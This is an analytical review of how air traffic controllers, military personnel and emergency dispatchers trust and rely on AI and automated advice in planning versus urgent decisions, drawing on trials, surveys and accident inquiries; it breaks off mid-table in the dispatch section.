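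The software used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices score best. It simulated the day in 10-minute steps and treated each flight as a decision-maker that could add up to 10 minutes to its own delay at each step until it reached a maximum. Because such a network gives no reasons for its choices, the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree showed which factors favoured a choice and which favoured an alternative. Since the tree did not make the original choices, its explanations are accurate only to the extent that it imitates the network well.

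The radar prototype supported the executive controller, who gives instructions to pilots. It projected each flight's path 10 minutes ahead and looked for pairs of aircraft that would come closer than the required minimum. Every 30 seconds it could recommend a change of heading, altitude or speed, or a direct route to a later point in the flight plan. It also checked whether aircraft followed the instructions. Despite the 10-minute projection, controllers said they often had very little time between when a conflict was detected and when they had to solve it.

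This prototype showed a table with the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the expected separation and a bar for severity, along with a ranked list of possible instructions. It had no separate component for explanations. The researchers kept the display simple because controllers would have little time to read it.

Each set of simulations lasted three days. The flow managers spent the first day in training, then worked on some of Madrid's busiest days of 2019, which the software had not been trained on. The controllers' simulations took place several months later. They handled recorded traffic from the summer of 2019 in two high-altitude Madrid sectors, one at a time, while someone played the pilots. They worked without the second controller who normally helps with planning, and their software had been trained on Barcelona's sectors.

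### The flow managers' view

Flow managers found the planning tools useful but thought they gave too much information. They said they would not consult the step-by-step history of each solution during normal work, although it might help with training and certification. They also wanted to see the effects on each sector before the effects on individual flights, because that is how they usually think about the problem.

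At level 2, a single proposal could cover hotspots in several sectors, and flow managers had to implement all of it or none. This makes acceptance hard to interpret, because a flow manager who accepts a proposal with ten measures may trust all ten, or may dislike two and still prefer the proposal to starting again.

Flow managers agreed that level 3 was feasible and did not ask for many explanations. They wanted the system to be effective and expected to come to trust it through continued use. As a precedent, they pointed to CASA, the algorithm that EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, uses to allocate delays. They trust CASA because it solves the imbalances, even though it is a black box to them.

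This comes close to trust transfer between systems, since experience with CASA seems to have made flow managers more open to another opaque algorithm. However, both systems are used for planning. CASA also only allocates delays after someone has decided where to restrict traffic, whereas the prototype chose the restrictions too, so CASA's record is evidence about only part of what level 3 would involve. Flow managers seem to have recognised that the prototype raised other questions, since they asked for guarantees that it would not favour particular airlines or countries.

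Two features of the trial may have made automation look better than it would in daily work. At level 1, the lowest level of automation, participants had to calculate delays by hand without CASA, so they had less automation than they normally use. They also tried the system for only two days after training, so they could predict that continued use would build trust but couldn't test this.

### The controllers' view

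Controllers quickly understood the conflict tool and considered levels 1 and 2 workable. They wanted one recommended solution by default, with the option to ask for more. They also wanted the advice to stay within practical limits, such as the highest altitude an aircraft can reach, and to use the aircraft's planned moves, for instance by descending a flight that was about to descend anyway.

Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions removed the conflict. This was not necessarily over-reliance, because two aircraft can usually pass safely in several ways and a controller may reasonably accept one she would not have chosen. Valle and colleagues do not report how often this happened or compare the accepted solutions with the controllers' own, so it is unclear whether controllers gave up better solutions to save time.

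Opinions on level 3 were mixed. Controllers generally expected that if they only monitored the system, they would gradually lose the skill to take over when it failed. They wanted the system to warn them when it malfunctioned, and they wanted enough training to regain control.

This worry differs from distrust of the system's advice, because a controller could believe that a system is almost always right and still oppose level 3. In an invented example, a system fails 100 times a year, and controllers who practise every day fail to recover from 1 per cent of those failures, so there is one serious event a year. A better system fails only 10 times a year, but controllers who have spent years monitoring it fail to recover from 20 per cent of the failures, so there are two serious events a year.

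The researchers also staged malfunctions at level 3. In every run the controller noticed the problem and solved the remaining conflicts by hand, which Valle and colleagues say they expected from well-trained controllers. The result is reassuring about those controllers' skill at the time, but it doesn't address their fear, because three days of simulation can't reproduce years without practice. Valle and colleagues also don't give the number of runs. Even if controllers detected ten malfunctions out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With thirty out of thirty, it could be as high as 10 per cent.

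### How much of the difference comes from the level?

Work at the planning desk and at the radar screen differs in time pressure and stakes, but the two trials also differed in ways unrelated to the level of authority.

| | Flow managers | Controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Balance the next day's traffic | Solve conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead |
| Explanations | A decision tree, a step-by-step history and comparisons between scenarios | Details of the conflict and a ranked list of instructions |
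| Airspace the software learned from | All of Spain | Barcelona's sectors |
| Airspace in the trial | Madrid | Madrid |
| Precedent that participants cited for level 3 | CASA | None reported |
| View of level 3 | Feasible | Divided |

The researchers also used lessons from the planning trial to design the radar trial, so the controllers' tool already took account of some of the flow managers' complaints. If this had any effect, it should have made the controllers more favourable towards the tool. The unfamiliar airspace may have made them less favourable by making the software's solutions worse.

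Even so, the level of authority is a plausible reason for the disagreement about level 3. Losing some skill would matter less to a flow manager, who has time to ask a colleague, than to a controller, who must recover at once. But the result would also be explained by flow managers' experience, since they already work with an algorithm that acts on its own and have seen it succeed. Controllers might come to accept level 3 after a similar experience.

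Although the two groups differed on level 3, both accepted level 2 and thought they needed few explanations during operations. Valle and colleagues conclude from both trials that people would rather see the effect of a solution than an explanation of how the system reached it. TAPAS therefore offers little evidence that controllers would reject AI used only for decision support.

Valle and colleagues also conclude that trust takes a long time to build and that one bad failure can destroy it quickly, especially at the radar. This agrees with the experiments in which errors changed trust more than successes did, but the trials were too short to observe such changes. The evidence came from questionnaires, debriefings and researchers watching over participants' shoulders, and Valle and colleagues recommend more extensive measures of human performance. José Manuel Cordero, the project's coordinator,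 told CORDIS that the trials showed "impressive user acceptance", which is more favourable than the controllers' mixed views on level 3 support.

TAPAS could have tested transfer with a small design change. Some controllers could have used the planning prototype for a few days before trying the radar tool, while others started with the radar tool. Any difference in trust or decisions between the two groups would then have been evidence about the effect of planning experience.

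### Advice in a controller's own style

A controller can judge local advice by whether it resembles what she would have done herself, which a planning record doesn't reveal. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested the effect of this resemblance with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden as part of MAHALO, another European project. The analysis covered 32 of them because the data from the other two were faulty.

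The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn whenever it detected a conflict. Some recommendations imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, some imitated those of the whole group, and some came from a model that didn't use controllers' preferences and was designed to avoid conflicts with the smallest detour. The researchers also varied how much information about the advice appeared on the screen.

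Each controller saw every kind of advice on two conflicts, one with aircraft converging at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

| Country | Conflict | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | First | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy | Second | 7.7 nautical miles | No consistent preference |
| Sweden | First | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
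| Sweden | Second | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice, which was modelled on controllers' own solutions, did not always lead to smaller changes in separation distance. In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when they received optimised advice and 1.62 when they received personal advice. In the first Swedish conflict, the averages were 2.02 nautical miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice.

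One reason may be that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each situation, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and recommended small turns that left a fairly narrow gap between aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and left a wider gap.

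Westin and colleagues then divided controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the one that the optimised advice aimed for. Those whose usual distance was closer to the advice's target mostly responded better. Of 84 comparisons (seven measures, four combinations of country and conflict, and three amounts of information), eleven were statistically significant, and ten of those favoured this group. About four would be significant by chance. This is only a rough check because the measures are related, but it supports the idea that separation distance matters to controllers.

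The experiment recorded what controllers thought of the advice and what they did with it, but did not ask them to rate their trust. "Acceptance" covered responses ranging from following the advice exactly to turning the aircraft the other way, and only the Swedish version let controllers reject the advice outright. Controllers in TAPAS seemed readier to accept solutions they disagreed with. This may be because controllers in MAHALO could adjust the heading before executing it, so they had less reason to accept the advice unchanged.

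Controllers easily accept advice that resembles their own solutions, whether or not it is the best. If a controller tends to leave wide gaps between aircraft, a tool that copies her will seem sensible to her and will repeat any unnecessary detours. A high acceptance rate for personalized advice could therefore reflect familiarity, and the employer would learn little from it about the tool's quality.

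Differences in style also limit how much a good planning record can raise a controller's trust. Suppose a controller is very confident in the AI when she starts at the radar because its traffic plans were good, but its first recommendation turns an aircraft much later than she would have. Having seen that the tool works differently from her, she may correct or ignore it despite its good plans. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, controllers in MAHALO were open to the tool but reluctant to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

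### Planning with little time to check

Flow managers can also lack time to inspect advice, for instance when storms close several routes at once. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (*Traffic Flow Management Tools*, 2017) simulated this situation for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their 16 participants worked at the agency's technical centre, many of them in research, and none had managed traffic flow.

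In each of ten scenarios, participants had four minutes to reroute five flights around bad weather. They also had to report overcrowded sectors and keep up with messages, which arrived at either a low or a high rate. Each possible route had a score based on weather, congestion and delay, which the researchers used to judge participants' choices. In eight scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three for each flight. When it recommended one, the reliable version picked the best route for four of the five flights, and the unreliable version picked it for none of them.

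Participants could look up the details of other routes, but each request took three seconds. When they had few other duties, they had time to find better routes, so the unreliable tool did little harm. When they were busy, they relied on the tool more, and its poor recommendations lowered their scores. The participants were novices doing a simplified task, and Woroch and colleagues say the experiment needs repeating with traffic managers. But the result came from a planning task and fits the findings on time pressure.

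A tool's planning record could also mislead a controller. Suppose the tool's recommendations are right 60 per cent of the time, and flow managers with time to check them correct 80 per cent of the errors without changing any good advice. The final plans will be right 92 per cent of the time. A controller who hears how well the plans turn out may credit the tool with all of that success. If she then follows its local advice without checking, and it is no more accurate there, she will be wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of the 8 per cent she expects.

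An employer can avoid this mistake by recording the tool's original recommendations along with the final plans. Comparing the two shows how much of the success came from the people who corrected the recommendations.

Half of the participants had extra training on how the tool produced its recommendations and when these were reliable. They did better than the other half when busy, but the training made little difference when they had time to check. Each group had only eight people, so this result needs more support. In a later experiment at the same laboratory, Woroch and Zingale (2019) compared training methods (*Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*).

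Knowing when a tool is reliable can be more useful than knowing how often it is. Woroch and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some people who knew that an aid was about 80 per cent reliable agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. In a choice between two options, someone who does this at random will be right only 68 per cent of the time, because she follows some bad advice and rejects some good advice. She would be right 80 per cent of the time if she always agreed. Her trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated, but she relies on it badly because she can't tell its good advice from its bad.

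### What controllers say about learning to trust a tool

British controllers describe learning this distinction through use. A professor of social informatics at the University of Warwick observed and interviewed them for Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are studying AI support for controllers. In the professor's article in Stuff, one controller recalls that colleagues were nervous when an automated conflict alert first arrived, but soon gained confidence in it and learned to recognise the few situations in which it was wrong.

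That confidence came from local experience and was specific to one function. Flow managers likewise came to trust CASA by watching it work. But a conflict alert only draws attention to a problem, and controllers can check it more easily than a recommended turn.

Controllers in the British interviews wanted an AI agent to show why its suggestions were good, and some worried about black boxes. Another controller saw an advantage in an AI agent's ability to consider the whole network and a flight's full path, since a controller sees only part of it. A planning tool would demonstrate this kind of ability, so success in planning might give this controller, at least, a reason to welcome AI advice at the radar. The article reports interviews and observation but no trial of an AI agent, so it can't show whether controllers would follow an agent's advice.

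Explanations had a clearer benefit in France. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared conflict advice with and without an explanatory heat map among 11 experts and 10 students in the last stage of controller training. The experts, most of them instructors, had an average of 15 years of operational experience. With the heat map, brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload, and both groups were more willing to use the system.

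This result seems to conflict with TAPAS, where controllers wanted little explanation, and with MAHALO, where more information had no overall effect, but the studies measured different things. MAHALO measured how controllers responded to particular pieces of advice, while Cartocci and colleagues asked about willingness to use the system as a whole. In MAHALO, extra information about the planned separation could help controllers see that they disagreed with the advice. A controller may welcome a tool with explanations and then use them to reject more of its advice.

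The students expected the AI to affect their work more than the experts did. They had nearly finished training but had no operational routine to compare it with. If newly qualified controllers generally expect more from AI, an AI's good reputation at the planning desk may influence them more than it influences their experienced colleagues. Cartocci and colleagues did not test this. Their students were also about 19 years younger than the experts on average, so age could explain some of the difference.

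### When two advisers disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews received opposite instructions from an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was responsible for a wide area, and from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system aboard each aircraft. TCAS is conventional software without machine learning, but it advises people who have only seconds to act.

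A Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

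The controller had a wider view than TCAS, but he could not see which maneuvers it had recommended to the pilots. TCAS coordinated its recommendations so that one aircraft would climb while the other descended. That coordination fails if one crew does the opposite of what TCAS recommends.

In their 2004 report, Germany's accident investigators criticised the rules as well as the decisions made that night. International and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian aircraft's operating manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. The crew may have followed the controller because their manual and training gave him priority, so their choice is poor evidence of which adviser they trusted more.

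In late 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets common rules for aviation, made it explicit that if TCAS and a controller give contradictory instructions, pilots must follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

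The rule gives priority to the local adviser in the last seconds before a possible collision and leaves the controller in charge the rest of the time. Pilots therefore don't have to decide which adviser to trust when they have no time to compare them. A controller with AI tools at both levels could face a similar disagreement, for example if tomorrow's traffic plan depends on a flight keeping its route and the conflict tool recommends turning it. She needs to know in advance which tool takes priority, so that she doesn't choose based on her general opinion of either one.

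## Do soldiers and officers trust AI differently at headquarters and in the field?

Armed forces often decide in advance when people should follow a machine, as aviation did with TCAS, its collision-avoidance system. A soldier who follows an AI's advice may therefore be obeying a rule from headquarters rather than trusting the AI. In one survey, senior US officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions without human oversight. In experiments, military personnel have been warier of AI than many scholars expected. Yet in Iraq in 2003, US Army crews relied on mistaken warnings from the Patriot air-defence system and shot down two friendly aircraft.

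Headquarters also has less time than it used to. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes Maven, a US system that combines battlefield data and helps staff identify targets. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders the information for a decision within minutes, instead of the hours or days this once took. They were still making decisions about a wide area, but at a pace closer to that of local decisions. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a unit that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how much anyone trusted the system or whether its output was right.

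### What senior officers say about each level

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). Officers read about AI used either for tactical decisions on the battlefield or for strategic decisions about the war as a whole, with either humans or machines in control. A baseline group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor who was in control. All the officers then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the technology and how much they supported its use.

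Compared with the baseline group, trust was 10.5 per cent lower when AI helped with strategy under human oversight and 18.8 per cent lower when it did so under machine oversight. Officers trusted the latter least of the four uses, so at least under machine oversight, they trusted AI more on the battlefield than in strategy. However, that comparison concerns autonomous systems, because only AI under human oversight counts as decision support.

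Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Their support was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the baseline group. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. If so, commanders at headquarters could send a system into the field that neither they nor its users trust.

Each officer rated only one use, so the survey can't show whether good experience at one level changes trust at another. The officers were also a convenience sample, and many rated battlefield tools when they were about to leave the battlefield for a staff or command post, so a platoon leader might answer differently.

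Lushenko ran a second experiment at the same colleges in the same month to find out which features of a system affect trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint design, in which people rate several invented scenarios that differ in many ways at once. Each officer rated nine scenarios, and a computer randomly varied nine features in each, such as the AI's precision and the number of civilian casualties. Because the features vary independently, the effects of the others average out, and the effect of one feature is a difference between two averages:

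$$\text{effect} = \bar T_{\text{feature}} - \bar T_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here $\bar T$ is average trust across all the scenarios that contain a given version of the feature. Lushenko rescaled trust to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for AI with maximum precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision, so the effect was 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale.

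| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0 to 2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

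Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust, but even at the highest number of casualties, average trust was 0.47, just below the middle of the scale. Officers preferred shared control to both manual operation and full autonomy. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the AI worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or by which other countries had adopted it.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but they are better evidence of what senior officers want from AI used in the field. In the scenario, officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology, and the features included strikes and communications relay. The scenario did not mention strategic deliberation.

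Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply to tactics, campaign planning and strategy, since senior officers have to connect all three. He also cites research by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers considered similar factors when judging AI at each level. His experiment did not test this claim, and he invites researchers who disagree to repeat it with explicitly strategic scenarios. His earlier survey found that average trust differs between levels. Both findings could be true, because officers might want precision and human control at every level but still be more doubtful that AI can give useful strategic advice.

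The scenarios also told officers the outcome, such as many civilian casualties, but a commander has to decide whether to rely on a system before knowing the result. The largest effect in the table therefore shows how senior officers would judge a system after a disaster more than how they would treat its advice beforehand.

Danger to their own side may also affect soldiers' preferences. Lushenko cites a study by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, which is a local, urgent situation.

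### When the same information comes from a person

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest military experiment on how people act on AI advice. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested how it affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. In two experiments, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

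*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The researchers found no automation bias. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between the two sources disappeared.

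The larger gap at high stakes could mean that people trust AI less when more lives are at risk. It could also arise if their trust stayed the same. Suppose an officer approves an action only when she thinks the information behind it is likely enough to be right. If $p$ is that likelihood, $V$ the value of acting on correct information and $L$ the harm of acting on wrong information, she should approve when

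$$p > \frac{L}{V+L}$$

In an invented example, a decision-maker thinks the human source is right 92 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent. If a mistake is three times as bad as a correct decision is good, she needs to be 75 per cent sure, so she will accept either source. If a mistake is nine times as bad, she needs to be 90 per cent sure and will accept only the human source. Her opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but she rejects it only when the stakes are high.

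Whether her caution is a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. More detail may help her judge its accuracy, but it could also make wrong information more convincing. The abstract describes participants' evaluations as more thoughtful, which is encouraging, but those evaluations can still be wrong.

Detail may help less in the field, because a soldier with half a minute may have to judge by the source alone. Participants seem to have done this when they had little detail. This is an inference, because the published summaries do not describe a comparison between different amounts of time.

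Reports from the war in Gaza seem to conflict with the experiment. CIGI's *AI at War* recounts an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants. According to the investigation, people often approved its output in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

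If commanders set that level, operators may have approved the system's output quickly because their superiors had already decided what counted as sufficient evidence. An experiment that asks people for their own judgement removes this pressure, so soldiers could be averse to AI in an experiment but comply with it at work without changing their beliefs.

A decision at headquarters to produce more recommendations can also make the review of each one more hurried, even if nobody intends it. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day. One person reviewing 50 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

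### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, so they could distinguish following bad advice from rejecting good advice.

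They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These people came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in AI (0–1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, when the AI's advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
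| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, but the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have predicted the difference in over-reliance.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, the public did little better than guessing between two options, and people who can't identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to reject advice about it. The cadets were still better calibrated after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when generative AI had become widely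 known.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe them as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. But their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the design should have produced only about 524 in total (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in four ninths of them). If so, a cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI gave the same one would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI.

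The experiment also tested the effect of reputation by telling participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the extensively tested adviser, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Among the public in this comparison, neither description had a significant effect.

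Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Outside the experiment, giving more weight to a tested adviser would usually be sensible. In the experiment, however, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of how they described the adviser, so the description was useless for judging the advice. The cadets had no way of knowing this. They may be similarly unable to tell whether "extensive testing" of a planning tool covered the urgent decisions they now have to use it for.

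### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

The public sample came from a larger survey in which Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

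They expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, since they may be confident without knowing its limits. Their statistical model supports this. The chance that someone changed their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with no background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those at the top.

The fall in reliance among people with the most AI background is less certain than the rise before it. In the model, reliance peaks at a background score of about 0.42. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most respondents, more background in AI went with more reliance. The figure of 16 per cent also appears to be the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores anyone reached, the curve gives about 19 per cent, only slightly less than for people with no background in AI.

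Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counts every changed answer, including changes made when the AI's advice was right. It therefore measures how much people relied on the AI, not how often they showed automation bias by following wrong advice.

Several other factors had smaller effects on how often people followed the AI:

| Factor | Change in the chance of switching answers after AI advice |
|---|---|
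| Harder round (less time or less visible aircraft) | +3.5 percentage points |
| AI described as extensively tested | +1.7 percentage points |
| Each extra correct answer in practice | −1.1 percentage points |

The difficulty of the round affected people's reliance on the AI about twice as much as the AI's reputation did. If this also holds in the field, a soldier's reliance may depend more on how well she can see the situation for herself than on what she heard about the tool at headquarters. People who had done well during practice relied on the AI less, which fits the role of self-confidence in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

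### What the experiments leave out

None of these participants was in danger, short of sleep or responsible for a real decision, and Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the stress of a crisis. The participants also worked alone, whereas a soldier usually belongs to a crew and answers to a superior. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with teams could test how standing orders affect reliance on AI.

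The West Point task may also underestimate over-reliance on accurate tools, because its advice was wrong as often as it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Cadets who had used a nearly perfect aid for months might follow its rare mistakes more than 8 per cent of the time. The task also could not reveal errors of omission, because participants always had to give their own answer before they received advice.

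Command exercises could include rank, fatigue and teamwork without the danger of combat. However, no known published exercise from 2025 or 2026 gave the same AI planning aid to a headquarters and the units below it and then measured trust, reliance and accuracy at both levels.

### Patriot and its reputation

The Patriot missile system offers evidence from real combat, though about conventional automation rather than modern AI. It tracks and classifies objects in the air and can engage them automatically or with a crew's approval. It became famous in the 1991 Gulf War for intercepting Iraqi Scud missiles, but in 1992 the US General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot's engagements.

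In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people in all. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in how the system tracked aircraft and told friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of leaving the automation at its default settings.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into a US Patriot battery's shooting down of a British Tornado jet. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the US Army had trained such crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on general threats and did less to prepare them for false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew lacked some of its communications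 equipment, so it did not have the fullest available picture of the airspace.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for the Army, blamed uncritical trust in automation. He traced that trust to the crews on duty and also to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made over many years.

A system's good record of detecting missiles is a poor guide to how often it will mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. The next table shows how a hypothetical system would perform in two places if it flagged 99 per cent of enemy missiles and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of friendly flights.

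| | Few friendly flights | Many friendly flights |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 50 | 10 |
| Friendly flights | 50 | 40,000 |
| Missiles correctly flagged | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Friendly aircraft flagged as missiles | 0.05 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 0.1% | 80% |

Although the system is identical in both settings, a crew that learned to trust its alarms in the first would be badly wrong to trust them in the second. The invasion of Iraq was more like the second setting, with constant coalition flights and few Iraqi missiles.

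### Was this trust transfer?

Both of Patriot's roles were local and urgent, so the case does not show trust carrying over from planning to the field. At most, Patriot's reputation in one urgent task carried over to another. Individuals can also carry trust from one system to another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) mentions a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system started with some trust in other systems, even ones that might be less capable.

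However, nobody measured the Patriot crews' trust before the accidents, and their actions have other explanations. They had instructions to trust the system, little time, and few ways to check its output, so even a crew that doubted Patriot might have made the same decision. The two losses also involved different crews, so one crew's unusual trust in the system is unlikely to explain both.

Patriot's reputation probably influenced the people who wrote the rules more than the crews. Commanders and trainers who believed that the system had proved itself in 1991 had less reason to teach crews to question it. Crews would then have followed procedures based on that trust, whatever they believed. This fits Hawley's account, but the evidence is historical, and there is no comparison with a similar force whose system lacked Patriot's reputation.

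The nearest comparison to Patriot is the US Navy's Aegis, a combat system that tracks and can engage aircraft and missiles from warships. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They conclude that organisations can use similar technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. Ships and land batteries also face different threats and have different equipment, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in results was due to training.

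The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation supports a somewhat different account, in which the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. On that account, the crew were expecting an attack and misread data that could have shown them their mistake, rather than considering the system's advice and rejecting it.

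## Do clinicians and emergency dispatchers act on AI advice at the moment of care?

Clinicians often respond to AI advice during care, but accurate advice doesn't always improve decisions. In Copenhagen, a model detected more cardiac arrests than emergency dispatchers did, but its alerts did not measurably improve the dispatchers' performance. In five American hospitals, clinicians responded to nine in ten sepsis alerts. In experiments, doctors have also followed wrong advice when they had time to check it.

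Hospitals make planning decisions too. A bed manager can use a forecast of tomorrow's admissions to decide how many beds to free and how many nurses to call in. A doctor who gets an alert about one patient may have to decide within minutes whether to start treatment. Suppose 400 people will come to an emergency department tomorrow, and a forecast gives each of them the same 30 per cent chance of needing a bed. If that average is right and one patient's needs don't affect another's, the forecast of 120 beds will usually be within 18 of the number needed. The bed manager can plan with that, but a doctor can't use the forecast to decide which patients to admit.

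The Copenhagen trial, the American studies and the experiments with wrong advice all concern decisions about individual patients. They show how staff respond to local advice and, in one hospital, why staff came to trust it. They don't test whether a good bed forecast would make staff trust a bedside alert.

### Better detection without better decisions

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that estimated, for every second of an emergency call, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board.

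The software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019, including 1,110 about confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests detected | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly classified | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

For each call that the model flagged, the researchers randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher the alert. They then compared the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry confirmed a cardiac arrest.

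| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
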